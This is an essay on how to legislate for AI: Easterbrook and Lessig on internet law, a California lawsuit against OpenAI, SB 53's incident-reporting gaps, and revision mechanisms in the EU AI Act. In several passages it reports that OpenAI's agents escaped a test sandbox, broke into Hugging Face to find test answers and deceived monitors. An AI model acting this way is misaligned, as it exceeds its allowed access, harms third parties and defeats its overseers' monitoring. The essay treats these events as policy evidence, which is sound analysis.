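At a 1996 conference on internet law, the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook argued that internet law was not a subject of its own. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) compares it to a law-school course on horses. Such a course could cover horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses, but students would learn more from general courses on contracts and accidents. Easterbrook wanted lawmakers to get general intellectual property law right and then apply it to computer networks.

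This was partly because Easterbrook thought lawyers' predictions about new technology were "highly likely to be false". He expected his own knowledge of the internet to be out of date in five years, if not five months. Where nobody knew the best rule, he wanted people to make their own arrangements.

He favoured some new rules, such as property rights in internet domain names and a clear answer on whether authors control the electronic distribution of their work. Because legislatures often make mistakes, he wanted them to start with rules that people could easily reverse by contract. An author who owns the distribution right can let people pass copies on for free. If a statute cancels the right, the author can get it back only by making a contract with everyone who might pass the work on.

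This advice is useful for AI when the people affected can bargain, as an employer and a software company can, but nobody negotiates in advance with a company whose test might break into their servers.

Dickinson makes the modern version of the argument and adds a history in which people greet each new technology, from the printing press through magazines and elevators to video games, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that officials can never gather the scattered, changing knowledge that detailed rules would need. Dickinson concludes that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

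That history is selective, much as a list of failed statutes is. Fears about comic books look silly today, but elevators could kill people, and American states and cities still inspect them.

Sherry found that courts handled early internet questions better than Congress did, and prefers judges for a different reason: they reach a solution gradually, while Congress tries to supply one for everybody at once. But a gradual solution is better only if people can tolerate the harm in the meantime.

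Courts have already settled some AI disputes under existing law, without waiting for legislatures to define the technology. In 2025 a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law and rejected the radio host Mark Walters's claim over a false summary that ChatGPT had given a journalist. The claim failed partly because the journalist had not believed the summary and Walters had not lost anything by it.

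### Lessig's reply

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was in the audience in 1996, disagreed with Easterbrook. In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), he argued that four things constrain what people can do: law, social norms, prices, and the way the world around them is built. Online, the fourth constraint is code, meaning the software and hardware that make up the internet.

One of Lessig's examples is pornography. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child and refuse the sale, but a website in 1999 could not. Another is privacy. Shoppers would notice a guard who followed them around a store and wrote down everything they looked at, but they don't notice software that does the same. Both differences came from the way engineers had built the internet. Lessig pointed out that engineers could build it differently and that governments could push them to.

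If code regulates people, then a government that doesn't regulate code lets whoever writes it set the rules. Easterbrook himself, for example, suggested that every file carry instructions about copying, which programs would read and follow. Standards bodies and software firms would then write the rules on copying.

Lessig's point applies to AI. Before the July incident, OpenAI decided how to isolate its models, which filters to switch off and how closely to watch the test. Hacking was already illegal, but it was the sandbox that should have protected Hugging Face, which had no say in its design.

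Lessig's reply does not show that legislators would choose better, and they may know even less about sandboxes than they did about web browsers. But the reply does show that doing nothing isn't neutral, so anyone who wants to leave AI to existing law should be able to defend the choices developers make in the meantime.

### A test case in California

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither law is about AI, and the nuisance provisions go back to the state's 1872 civil code. The California Attorney General (2025) had already argued that existing state law applies to AI, and the lawsuit is a good test of that claim.

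Florida had taken a similar approach in June, when its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. According to PPC Land (2026), the claims include negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance and breaches of the state's trade-practices act.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored such tests closely, so the Attorney General argues that it both endangered and misled people.

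OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability is most likely to be enough without regulation when the people creating a risk know more about it than regulators do, can afford to pay for the harm, and are likely to face a lawsuit. AI developers plainly meet the first condition but may not meet the other two.

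Victims have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face detected the intruders, but OpenAI connected them to its own test. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have been able to prove who attacked it. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to Xinhua it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, so some of the others may have affected people who don't know it. Bonta's office has powers that private victims lack, yet it complains that OpenAI has responded to its 30 September subpoena with little beyond public information and redacted messages.

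Financial remedies also have limits. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, which would make the total far larger. But no sum would help if an escaped system killed people or did more damage than its developer could pay for.

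Supporters of the common law can fairly answer that courts do more than award money afterwards. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, which could prevent the next attack. But Easterbrook's objection applies here too, because a judge in San Francisco would have to decide what counts as a safe test of a hacking model, with evidence mostly from the two sides. The order would bind only one company, though, and the judge could modify it, so a mistake would spread less than a mistake in a statute.

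By early December the suit was less than three weeks old. It shows that a state can bring claims against an AI developer under existing law. Whether that law can make testing safer depends on rulings that could take years.

### Laws that make developers disclose

California had tried to regulate the most advanced models before, but in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI and other companies opposed it. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it gave too little weight to whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting.

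In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. It mostly requires developers to disclose their safety practices. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
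| Fullest duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Updating | Legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Rules from a new office in the state's financial regulator |

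Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It sets no particular standards for what a framework must contain, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law does, however, require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

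Because California's AI safety law relies little on technical detail, not much of it can go out of date. It also lets the state enforce a company's own promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had committed to publishing assessments, including of the danger of losing control of AI.

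The drawback is that a company can avoid breaking its promises by promising less. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if they came close to certain dangers.

### Why the July break-in went unreported

SB 53's incident-reporting rule did not cover the kind of event it most needed to. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

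The reason is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, such as injury or death. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain, the fourth applies only if all of these are true:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
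- it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
- the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the first two conditions are arguable in the July case, but the third is hard to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. KQED reports instead that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more convincing, because the test was designed to measure hacking inside a sandbox, and there is no sign that OpenAI meant it to make the models deceive anyone or attack a real company. But a definition this open to dispute is a poor basis for deciding whether to file a report within 15 days.

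The larger mistake was about when in a model's life danger appears. SB 53's reporting duties rest on the assumption that danger will appear as serious harm, mostly after release, but in July it appeared while a developer was testing an unreleased model. The same error about where risk arises also affected the Americans with Disabilities Act. In SB 53, it became apparent less than seven months after the law took effect.

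SB 53's updating provision may not catch the flaw in which incidents developers must report, because the Department of Technology's yearly advice concerns which developers and models the law should cover. The supercomputer export limits had a similar problem. Illinois and New York also copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so three states now have the same flaw in their reporting rules.

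Arnold and Llerena would make developers report events that reveal something unexpected or expose a security failure, even if nobody is harmed. They would let an agency refine the list of reportable events by rule, because nobody can say in advance which events will matter. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and a short notice followed by details later when a company is still dealing with the problem. They warn that if a company must report only what its own risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, it has a reason to do fewer of them.

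Some of the companies now want more regulation. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the July incident almost exactly, so the rule may miss other kinds of incident. The request also came in the final days of the legislative session.

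Newsom took a faster route in September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed two laws on independent auditing, one setting criteria for organizations that verify AI systems and the other requiring a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. The 2029 deadline gives those standards time to mature but leaves fewer checks on developers' safety claims until then.

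### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock, who described the misspecification problem, propose the most ambitious version of the information-first approach. They want governments to build the capacity to regulate powerful AI quickly, while holding back on heavy rules. This requires officials who can evaluate the models and legal powers to find out what developers know. The name refers to option value, and Winter and Bullock add that a government has to spend money and effort to keep a choice open.

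Several things have to be true for this to be the right strategy:

- AI may soon become powerful enough to need strong rules, since otherwise the preparation is wasted.
- Nobody yet knows which strong rules would work, since otherwise legislators should pass them now.
- Governments cannot build expertise and legal powers in a hurry, so they have to start before the need is clear.
- Gathering information costs much less, for developers and for the public, than premature rules would.
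- When the evidence arrives, governments will act on it before it is too late.

Events in 2026 support the first four better than the last. The July incident surprised regulators and showed that a reporting duty takes little work to write but is easy to write badly. Few people in 2024 would have predicted that models would break into another company to find the answers to a test, so detailed rules from that year would probably have missed it too.

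The last assumption is the weak one. A government can keep collecting reports and commissioning reviews for years, because preparing offends far fewer people than regulating does. Congress's old email rule shows that better information need not lead to an amendment. SB 53 carries the same risk, because the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature, which may have other priorities.

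The defence of preparation is that it makes action easier, even if it does not guarantee it. A state with no reporting system, experts or relevant statute would have taken longer to respond than California did. Newsom issued his order about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. But OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, without being required to by the state's reporting system, so the order is weak evidence for the value of that system.

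A legislature could reduce the risk of preparing endlessly by deciding in advance what evidence will trigger which duty, as the clauses in the next section do.

### Binding limits now

Others think preparing is too slow for the worst dangers. If an AI system could permanently escape human control, people might not get clear evidence of the danger until their last chance to act. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In the economic models of waiting, a large enough permanent loss justifies acting early, even with a law that nobody can repeal.

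Competition gives supporters of a binding law a second argument. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily, as The Next Web recounts. The employee was one of 1,134 AI insiders who had asked Washington for a way to slow the race. If the employee is right, a law that binds every company could bring about a slowdown that no single company can. Even OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing.

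The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

An article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), objects that the bill would reach systems people already use. This is a serious objection, because a ban on something that does not exist yet has to describe it through proxies. Waiting until a system is clearly superintelligent may be too late, but banning the traits that might lead there risks including ordinary products. For example, according to California's complaint, OpenAI's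 models have already escaped a test environment and deceived monitors, which might otherwise seem like good warning signs.

Supporters of a ban could reply that this is the purpose of a precursor rule, and that models which behave this way should not be in wide use. That position is coherent, but it makes the bill a law about present AI, and legislators have to weigh what people would lose by giving up those models. Sunstein's warning about irreversible harm on all sides applies to a ban too.

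In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI. A ban on one process is easier to defend than a ban on a general level of ability. But developers already use AI to speed up their own research, so the drafters would have to say how much help is too much and how an inspector would measure it.

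The incidents of 2026 do not show whether a ban is worth its drawbacks, and the known damage was limited. But detection worked badly, which weakens Rinehart's case for waiting because that case relies on it. OpenAI did not notice the escape for days and learned of it from the victim, and the state's law did not require a report. These failures support binding rules on how developers isolate and monitor their tests. Such rules would be far narrower than a ban and would not require anyone to define superintelligence.

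### Should Congress stop the states?

These state laws and lawsuits all depend on Congress leaving the states free to act. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call this preemption.

The first big attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and asked federal agencies to consider whether national rules could displace them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order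 cannot repeal a state statute, but an agency can sometimes override state law by regulation, only if Congress has given it the power.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Unions and consumer advocates also objected, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

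Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI laws by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

Like ICLE's proposal, the June draft would itself be a form of early codification, because it would write a guess about who should regulate AI into a statute. A preemption clause would also require Congress to separate laws about developing AI from laws about using it, a distinction that is hard to draw when a company tests its own agents on its own systems. The June draft would also codify in the more ordinary sense by writing existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

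The July incident shows how such a freeze could block a needed change to the law. If the draft had become law in June, California would probably have been unable to extend SB 53 to models in training, although the gap became obvious only weeks later. Unless the federal audits filled that gap, it could have stayed open until 2029.

One argument for a federal law is that if three states adopt the same faulty definition, three legislatures have to fix it, while Congress alone could fix a federal one. OpenAI has proposed a way around this problem, "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode remarked that this sounds like normal federalism. States could still correct mistakes under this approach, though in practice compatible laws may also be copies of one another.

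How much a federal freeze matters depends on whether Congress replaces the state rules. A national reporting duty that covered unreleased models would be better than three defective state ones. A freeze without a replacement would leave the country relying on general law, and even that would depend on the freeze's wording. If Congress preempted only laws written specifically for AI, Bonta could continue his suit against OpenAI under unfair competition and nuisance laws. If it also barred states from applying their general laws to AI development, the suit would be at risk.

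## How can a framework statute leave room for revision?

Drafters who expect to make mistakes can build ways of correcting them into the statute. They can let an agency change parts of it, schedule reviews, set an expiry date, or use terms that judges can interpret flexibly. Each method suits some kinds of mistake better than others, and each reduces certainty, accountability or protection from lobbying.

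### Delegated powers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets the Commission change several parts of the law by delegated act, most importantly the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold.

The EU AI Act lists particular high-risk uses under eight areas, including education, employment and border control. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of those areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven factors, including how autonomously a system acts, whether people can opt out, and whether the result is easy to reverse. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if this does not lower the overall level of protection.

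For example, the list includes software that prices life and health insurance, under the heading of essential services. The Commission could probably add home insurance if insurers' software began to shut people out of whole neighbourhoods. But it could not add an office agent that wrecks a small firm's accounts, because bookkeeping is in none of the eight areas and only Parliament and the Council can add an area. Article 7 also keeps the act's original assumption about purpose, since it covers only systems intended for a listed area.

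The Commission cannot use this power until 2 December 2027, since the 2026 amendment postponed Article 7 along with the high-risk duties. The delay is unfortunate because the list is easiest to correct before any firm has had to comply with it.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary". *Recital 111*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time". The Commission seems able to change the number and add other measures, but not to drop computation as a measure. American officials kept their measure of supercomputing power for years after it had failed, and the Commission could repeat that mistake. But it is better placed than they were because it can also designate individual models below the threshold.

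### How one threshold change would pass

Suppose the Commission wants to raise the threshold to 10^26. The EU AI Act's *Article 97* and the EU treaties set out most of the procedure:

1. The AI Office collects evidence from scientists, companies and campaigners, and drafts the change.
2. The Commission consults experts from every member state. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
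3. The Commission adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
4. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can rewrite the text.
5. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. It can do so sooner if both say early that they will not object.

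The change would take about four to seven months from the published draft, plus the time needed to prepare it. Parliament and the Council passed the whole 2026 amendment less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, so a delegated act may not save much time compared with urgent legislation. Its greater advantage is that it passes if Parliament and the Council do nothing, while a bill fails. That would help most with routine corrections that nobody opposes, such as fixing the American rule on old email.

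Parliament and the Council keep some control over the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. They granted it for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically for another five unless one of them opposes this at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke it at any time, though delegated acts already in force would remain in force.

### Has the Commission used these powers?

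The Commission has not changed the threshold, although governments began asking for a change before the duties on models started. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government wanted an update by 2 August 2025. That July, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

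By February 2026 the European Commission had put off work on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to its internal priorities for the year, which Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the text in force on 27 July, still shows a training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. National officials on the EU's AI Board discussed staff training, market surveillance and banned practices, among other things, in November, but Uuk (2026) does not mention the threshold in his account of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

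The threshold is the same nearly two years after France asked for a new one, although the Commission can change it without a vote. The Commission may have good reasons to leave it alone, since a higher threshold would miss more of the efficient models, and Bertuzzi describes a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. But the delay also shows that the power to revise a rule does not create a reason to use it, and the words "when necessary" leave the Commission to judge when a revision is needed.

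A deadline helps because someone can sue when an official misses it. An EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insecticides, gave the Commission until December 2013 to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also sets a deadline for a new power. According to the European Parliament and Council, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product-safety law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. The Commission still has no deadline for revising the compute threshold.

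Delegation also changes where lobbying happens. A company that wants a higher threshold can focus on the Commission and the national experts who advise it, and the public is less likely to notice than during a debate in Parliament. In this case, the French and German governments made the request openly enough for journalists to report it.

### How much can a legislature delegate?

Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only "non-essential" parts of a law, and the law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegation. In 2012 the EU's highest court annulled rules on sea patrols because they gave border guards powers over people on board ships. It held that such rules involved political choices only the legislature could make. New bans on kinds of AI probably involve such choices too. Article 97 of the AI Act does not list the article on banned practices among the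 parts the Commission can change, so lawmakers had to pass the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes themselves.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have made the definition of AI easier to change. It defined AI partly through an annex of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods, which the Commission could have updated by delegated act. Lawmakers replaced this with a broad definition in the body of the act. That definition is less likely to go out of date than a list of techniques, but if it does, correcting it will take a new law.

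In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when delegating power to it, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since the 1930s. In 2007, Bennett Moses thought the constitutional risk of delegation was small. She also relied on implied delegation, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In 2022, the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political importance, and in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) it ended the practice of implied delegation that Bennett Moses had relied on. An American AI statute should therefore name the figures and definitions that the agency may change, because judges may refuse to infer that power.

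Congress also could not copy the veto in Article 97. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure and sending it to the president. If the president supported an agency's bad threshold, Congress would therefore need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to overturn it.

American agencies can act fast when they want to. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then modified its chips to fall just outside the limits and kept selling them there. A year later, the department widened the restrictions with a rule that took effect in less than a week, before the department had considered public comments. Very little of that year was spent on procedure. The drawback of considering comments afterward is that nobody outside government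 can object until the rule already binds them.

### Scheduled reviews

The AI Act also tells the Commission when to reconsider it. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 112* sets these dates:

- Every year, the Commission must assess whether to change the list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices.
- By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must assess whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision works.
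- By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole act and propose amendments where appropriate.
- By August 2031, it must assess how well authorities have enforced the act.

Adding an area to the list also takes a new law. If the Commission concluded in August 2028 that AI agents need their own area and proposed one immediately, the change could take effect in spring 2029 at the speed of the 2026 amendment, or in late 2031 at the speed of the original act. The annual check does not cover the compute threshold, so the first review certain to include it is the general report in 2029.

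Winter and Bullock write that American agencies tend to treat compulsory reviews as formalities. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that reviews required by law usually led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. Part of the difference must come from selection, since agencies choose to review rules they already doubt. The finding is still a reason for caution about scheduled reviews, which cover good and bad rules alike.

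The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did much better. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years. The member countries can then tighten the schedule for listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, without each country ratifying the change, and have done so several times since 1990. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that countries ratify. Article 7 of the AI Act divides the power to make changes in much the same way, but the ozone reviews had the advantage that scientists could measure the damage and chemical companies had developed substitutes they were willing to sell.

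Dickinson and Frazier want a statute to specify who will review it, which measures count, and which findings require revision or repeal. Without these details, they warn, a review can turn into "bureaucratic pageantry". Colorado's 2026 act will be harder to review in this way because it dropped the yearly impact assessments.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier like that this shifts the burden of proof to the law's supporters, who must show that it works. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and most American states copied it within a few years. The reviews required by these laws led to many modest changes but took up a great deal of staff time and rarely led to the abolition of an important agency. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

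When a law has an expiry date, legislators can renew it unchanged, amend it or let it lapse, and Congress has done all three with one surveillance power. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress let the FBI obtain business records under secret court orders, and set the power to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it, and renewed it again, unchanged, in 2010 and 2011. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. At the 2015 deadline, Congress ended the bulk collection and renewed the rest. In 2020 the House and Senate could not agree on a further renewal, and the power lapsed.

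The deadline led to real reconsideration only when Congress had learned something new. This is a reason to combine a sunset clause with reporting duties in an AI statute, so that the legislature has some evidence when it has to vote.

Useful laws can also lapse by accident. A 2015 American statute protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks. It had broad support in both parties, but it expired on 30 September 2025 when Congress failed to pass a funding bill. Congress revived it about six weeks later, at first only until the end of January.

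Canadian banks' legal authority to do business expires on a set date unless Parliament extends it. Parliament has revised its banking law regularly under this system, though it has sometimes postponed the date. The deadline works because a lapse would be disastrous for both the banks and their customers, which gives everyone a reason to negotiate. Many AI companies, by contrast, would be happy to see a duty lapse. In the United States, a sunset clause would also make a rule easier to remove, because opponents would need only to block its renewal instead of winning a majority in both chambers to repeal it.

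A legislature could reduce this danger by letting only the proxy expire, while the duty to manage serious risks continues. For example, the statute could end the compute threshold after three years unless the regulator confirms or replaces it. If the threshold expired, officials would have to classify models by testing their capabilities, which would give companies a reason to want an up-to-date number.

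Under Article 97 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's delegated powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas under a sunset clause they would expire unless renewed. This prevents an accidental lapse but gives Parliament and the Council little reason to ask whether the powers have been useful.

### Duties that wait for a condition

A sunrise clause brings duties into force only when a stated condition is met. The European Commission proposed one for the AI Act's high-risk duties in November 2025, tying their start to the readiness of standards. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes*, the plan also set a latest start date of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring.

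National governments complained that the plan lacked clear criteria and predictability and didn't involve them enough, according to MLex's *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties*. Lawmakers dropped the condition and made the latest possible date the only date, so job applicants lost the chance of earlier protection. Under the original plan, if the standards had been ready by the end of 2026, the duties could have started six months later.

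A sunrise clause can also take effect only once there is evidence of danger. A statute might require outside testing of new models once a public laboratory finds that current ones can break out of a standard test environment. OpenAI's escaped agents would probably have met that condition in July 2026. Legislators would have agreed on the response before any particular company was in trouble, and would not have needed another vote after the incident.

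Such a clause has to give the decision to someone the industry does not control. Dickinson and Frazier would also make the start depend on whether the agency has the expertise to enforce the rule. This is sensible, but opponents could then stop the law simply by keeping the agency short of money. A latest start date would limit that tactic.

### Purpose clauses and general clauses

Winter and Bullock recommend that a statute state its purpose and tell judges to read every provision in that light. Even judges who normally follow the literal words would then have to consider the purpose. Drafters could also state that a compute threshold is a proxy for dangerous capabilities. This would remind officials not to protect the number for its own sake, and help judges deal with a company that stays just below it by artificial means.

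Winter and Bullock admit that little evidence exists for or against purpose clauses. The clauses are less helpful when a law has several purposes. The AI Act is meant to improve the EU's single market, encourage trustworthy AI, protect health, safety and rights, and support innovation, so lawyers on both sides of most disputes could cite one of its aims. A purpose clause also cannot easily overcome an express exclusion like the one that kept the Rio MP3 player outside American copying rules.

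General clauses go further by making the open-ended duty the rule itself. German judges could adjust debts after the hyperinflation of 1923 because section 242 of their civil code required good faith. Winter and Bullock's example is the American antitrust statute of 1890, which simply bans agreements in restraint of trade and is still in force. However, courts have sometimes been slow to correct their readings of it. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could never set a minimum price for shops selling its products, and it did not overrule that decision until 2007.

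The EU's new ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes includes a general duty to take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. Under the recitals of the amending law, adequacy depends on the state of the art, and possible measures include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. As engineers develop better safeguards, the duty becomes stricter without an amendment. But a small company may not know what is adequate until a regulator or court has decided a few cases.

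German courts used general clauses to enforce Nazi ideology, which shows that such clauses need outside limits. In 1958 West Germany's constitutional court required judges to interpret them in the light of constitutional rights. The case concerned Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official who had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, the director of the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß*. A lower court had ordered Lüth to stop, under a general clause in the civil code against immorally causing harm. The constitutional court held that freedom of expression protected his call.

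Drafters can add limits to a broad rule. EU consumer law combines a general ban on unfair commercial practices with a list of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness. An AI statute could likewise list the clear cases and the factors that judges must weigh in the others. It could also require the regulator to publish guidance, and reserve the largest fines for companies that ignored the list or the guidance.

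### Why neutral wording is not enough

Legislators often hope to avoid revision by writing technology-neutral laws. This can work, as it did with E-SIGN, the American law on electronic signatures. Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show the limits of this approach. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favours one product. A law that requires every car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road treats all existing brakes fairly, but would exclude a future car that avoided accidents by bouncing harmlessly off obstacles. A law against harmful collisions would allow the bouncing car but might not cover a vehicle that flies. The only wording that covers every possible invention is something like "all must act so as to preserve human life", which would be useless to a car designer.

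A law's effect can also reverse while its wording stays clear. Some American states once protected open grazing by letting farmers claim for damage by cattle only if they had fenced their land. Fencing a large farm was expensive, so the cattle usually roamed free. Barbed wire made fencing cheap, and the laws no longer kept the range open.

Bennett Moses advises drafting a law at the most general level at which it still works, and leaving the details to an agency that can update them. A vehicles law, for example, would empower an agency to write rules for safe vehicle design. It would also define a "highway" as a public route and a "document" as a preserved communication, with examples, because the everyday words might later be too narrow.

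Dickinson and Frazier are more pessimistic. They cite the US Copyright Act, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and say that courts have struggled to apply this language to AI. The example is weak because courts have had little trouble treating digital files as a medium. The main dispute over AI-generated works is about who the author is, which the phrase about media does not address. It is hard for drafters to write neutral language about an assumption they have not noticed, and the drafters of the 1976 Act took human authorship for granted.

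### Standards and regulatory sandboxes

Technical standards let engineers update the details while the statutory duty stays the same, but only once the standards have been written. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the European standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

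The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to the code of practice, which regulators can revise more easily. But a company that follows the code does not get the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

Relying on standards weakens accountability, because citizens cannot vote out a standards committee and many standards cost money to read. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that the public interest required access to standards that form part of EU law. Nevada's approach to self-driving cars is a sensible compromise, since a new version of the engineers' definitions takes effect there only if a state department adopts it.

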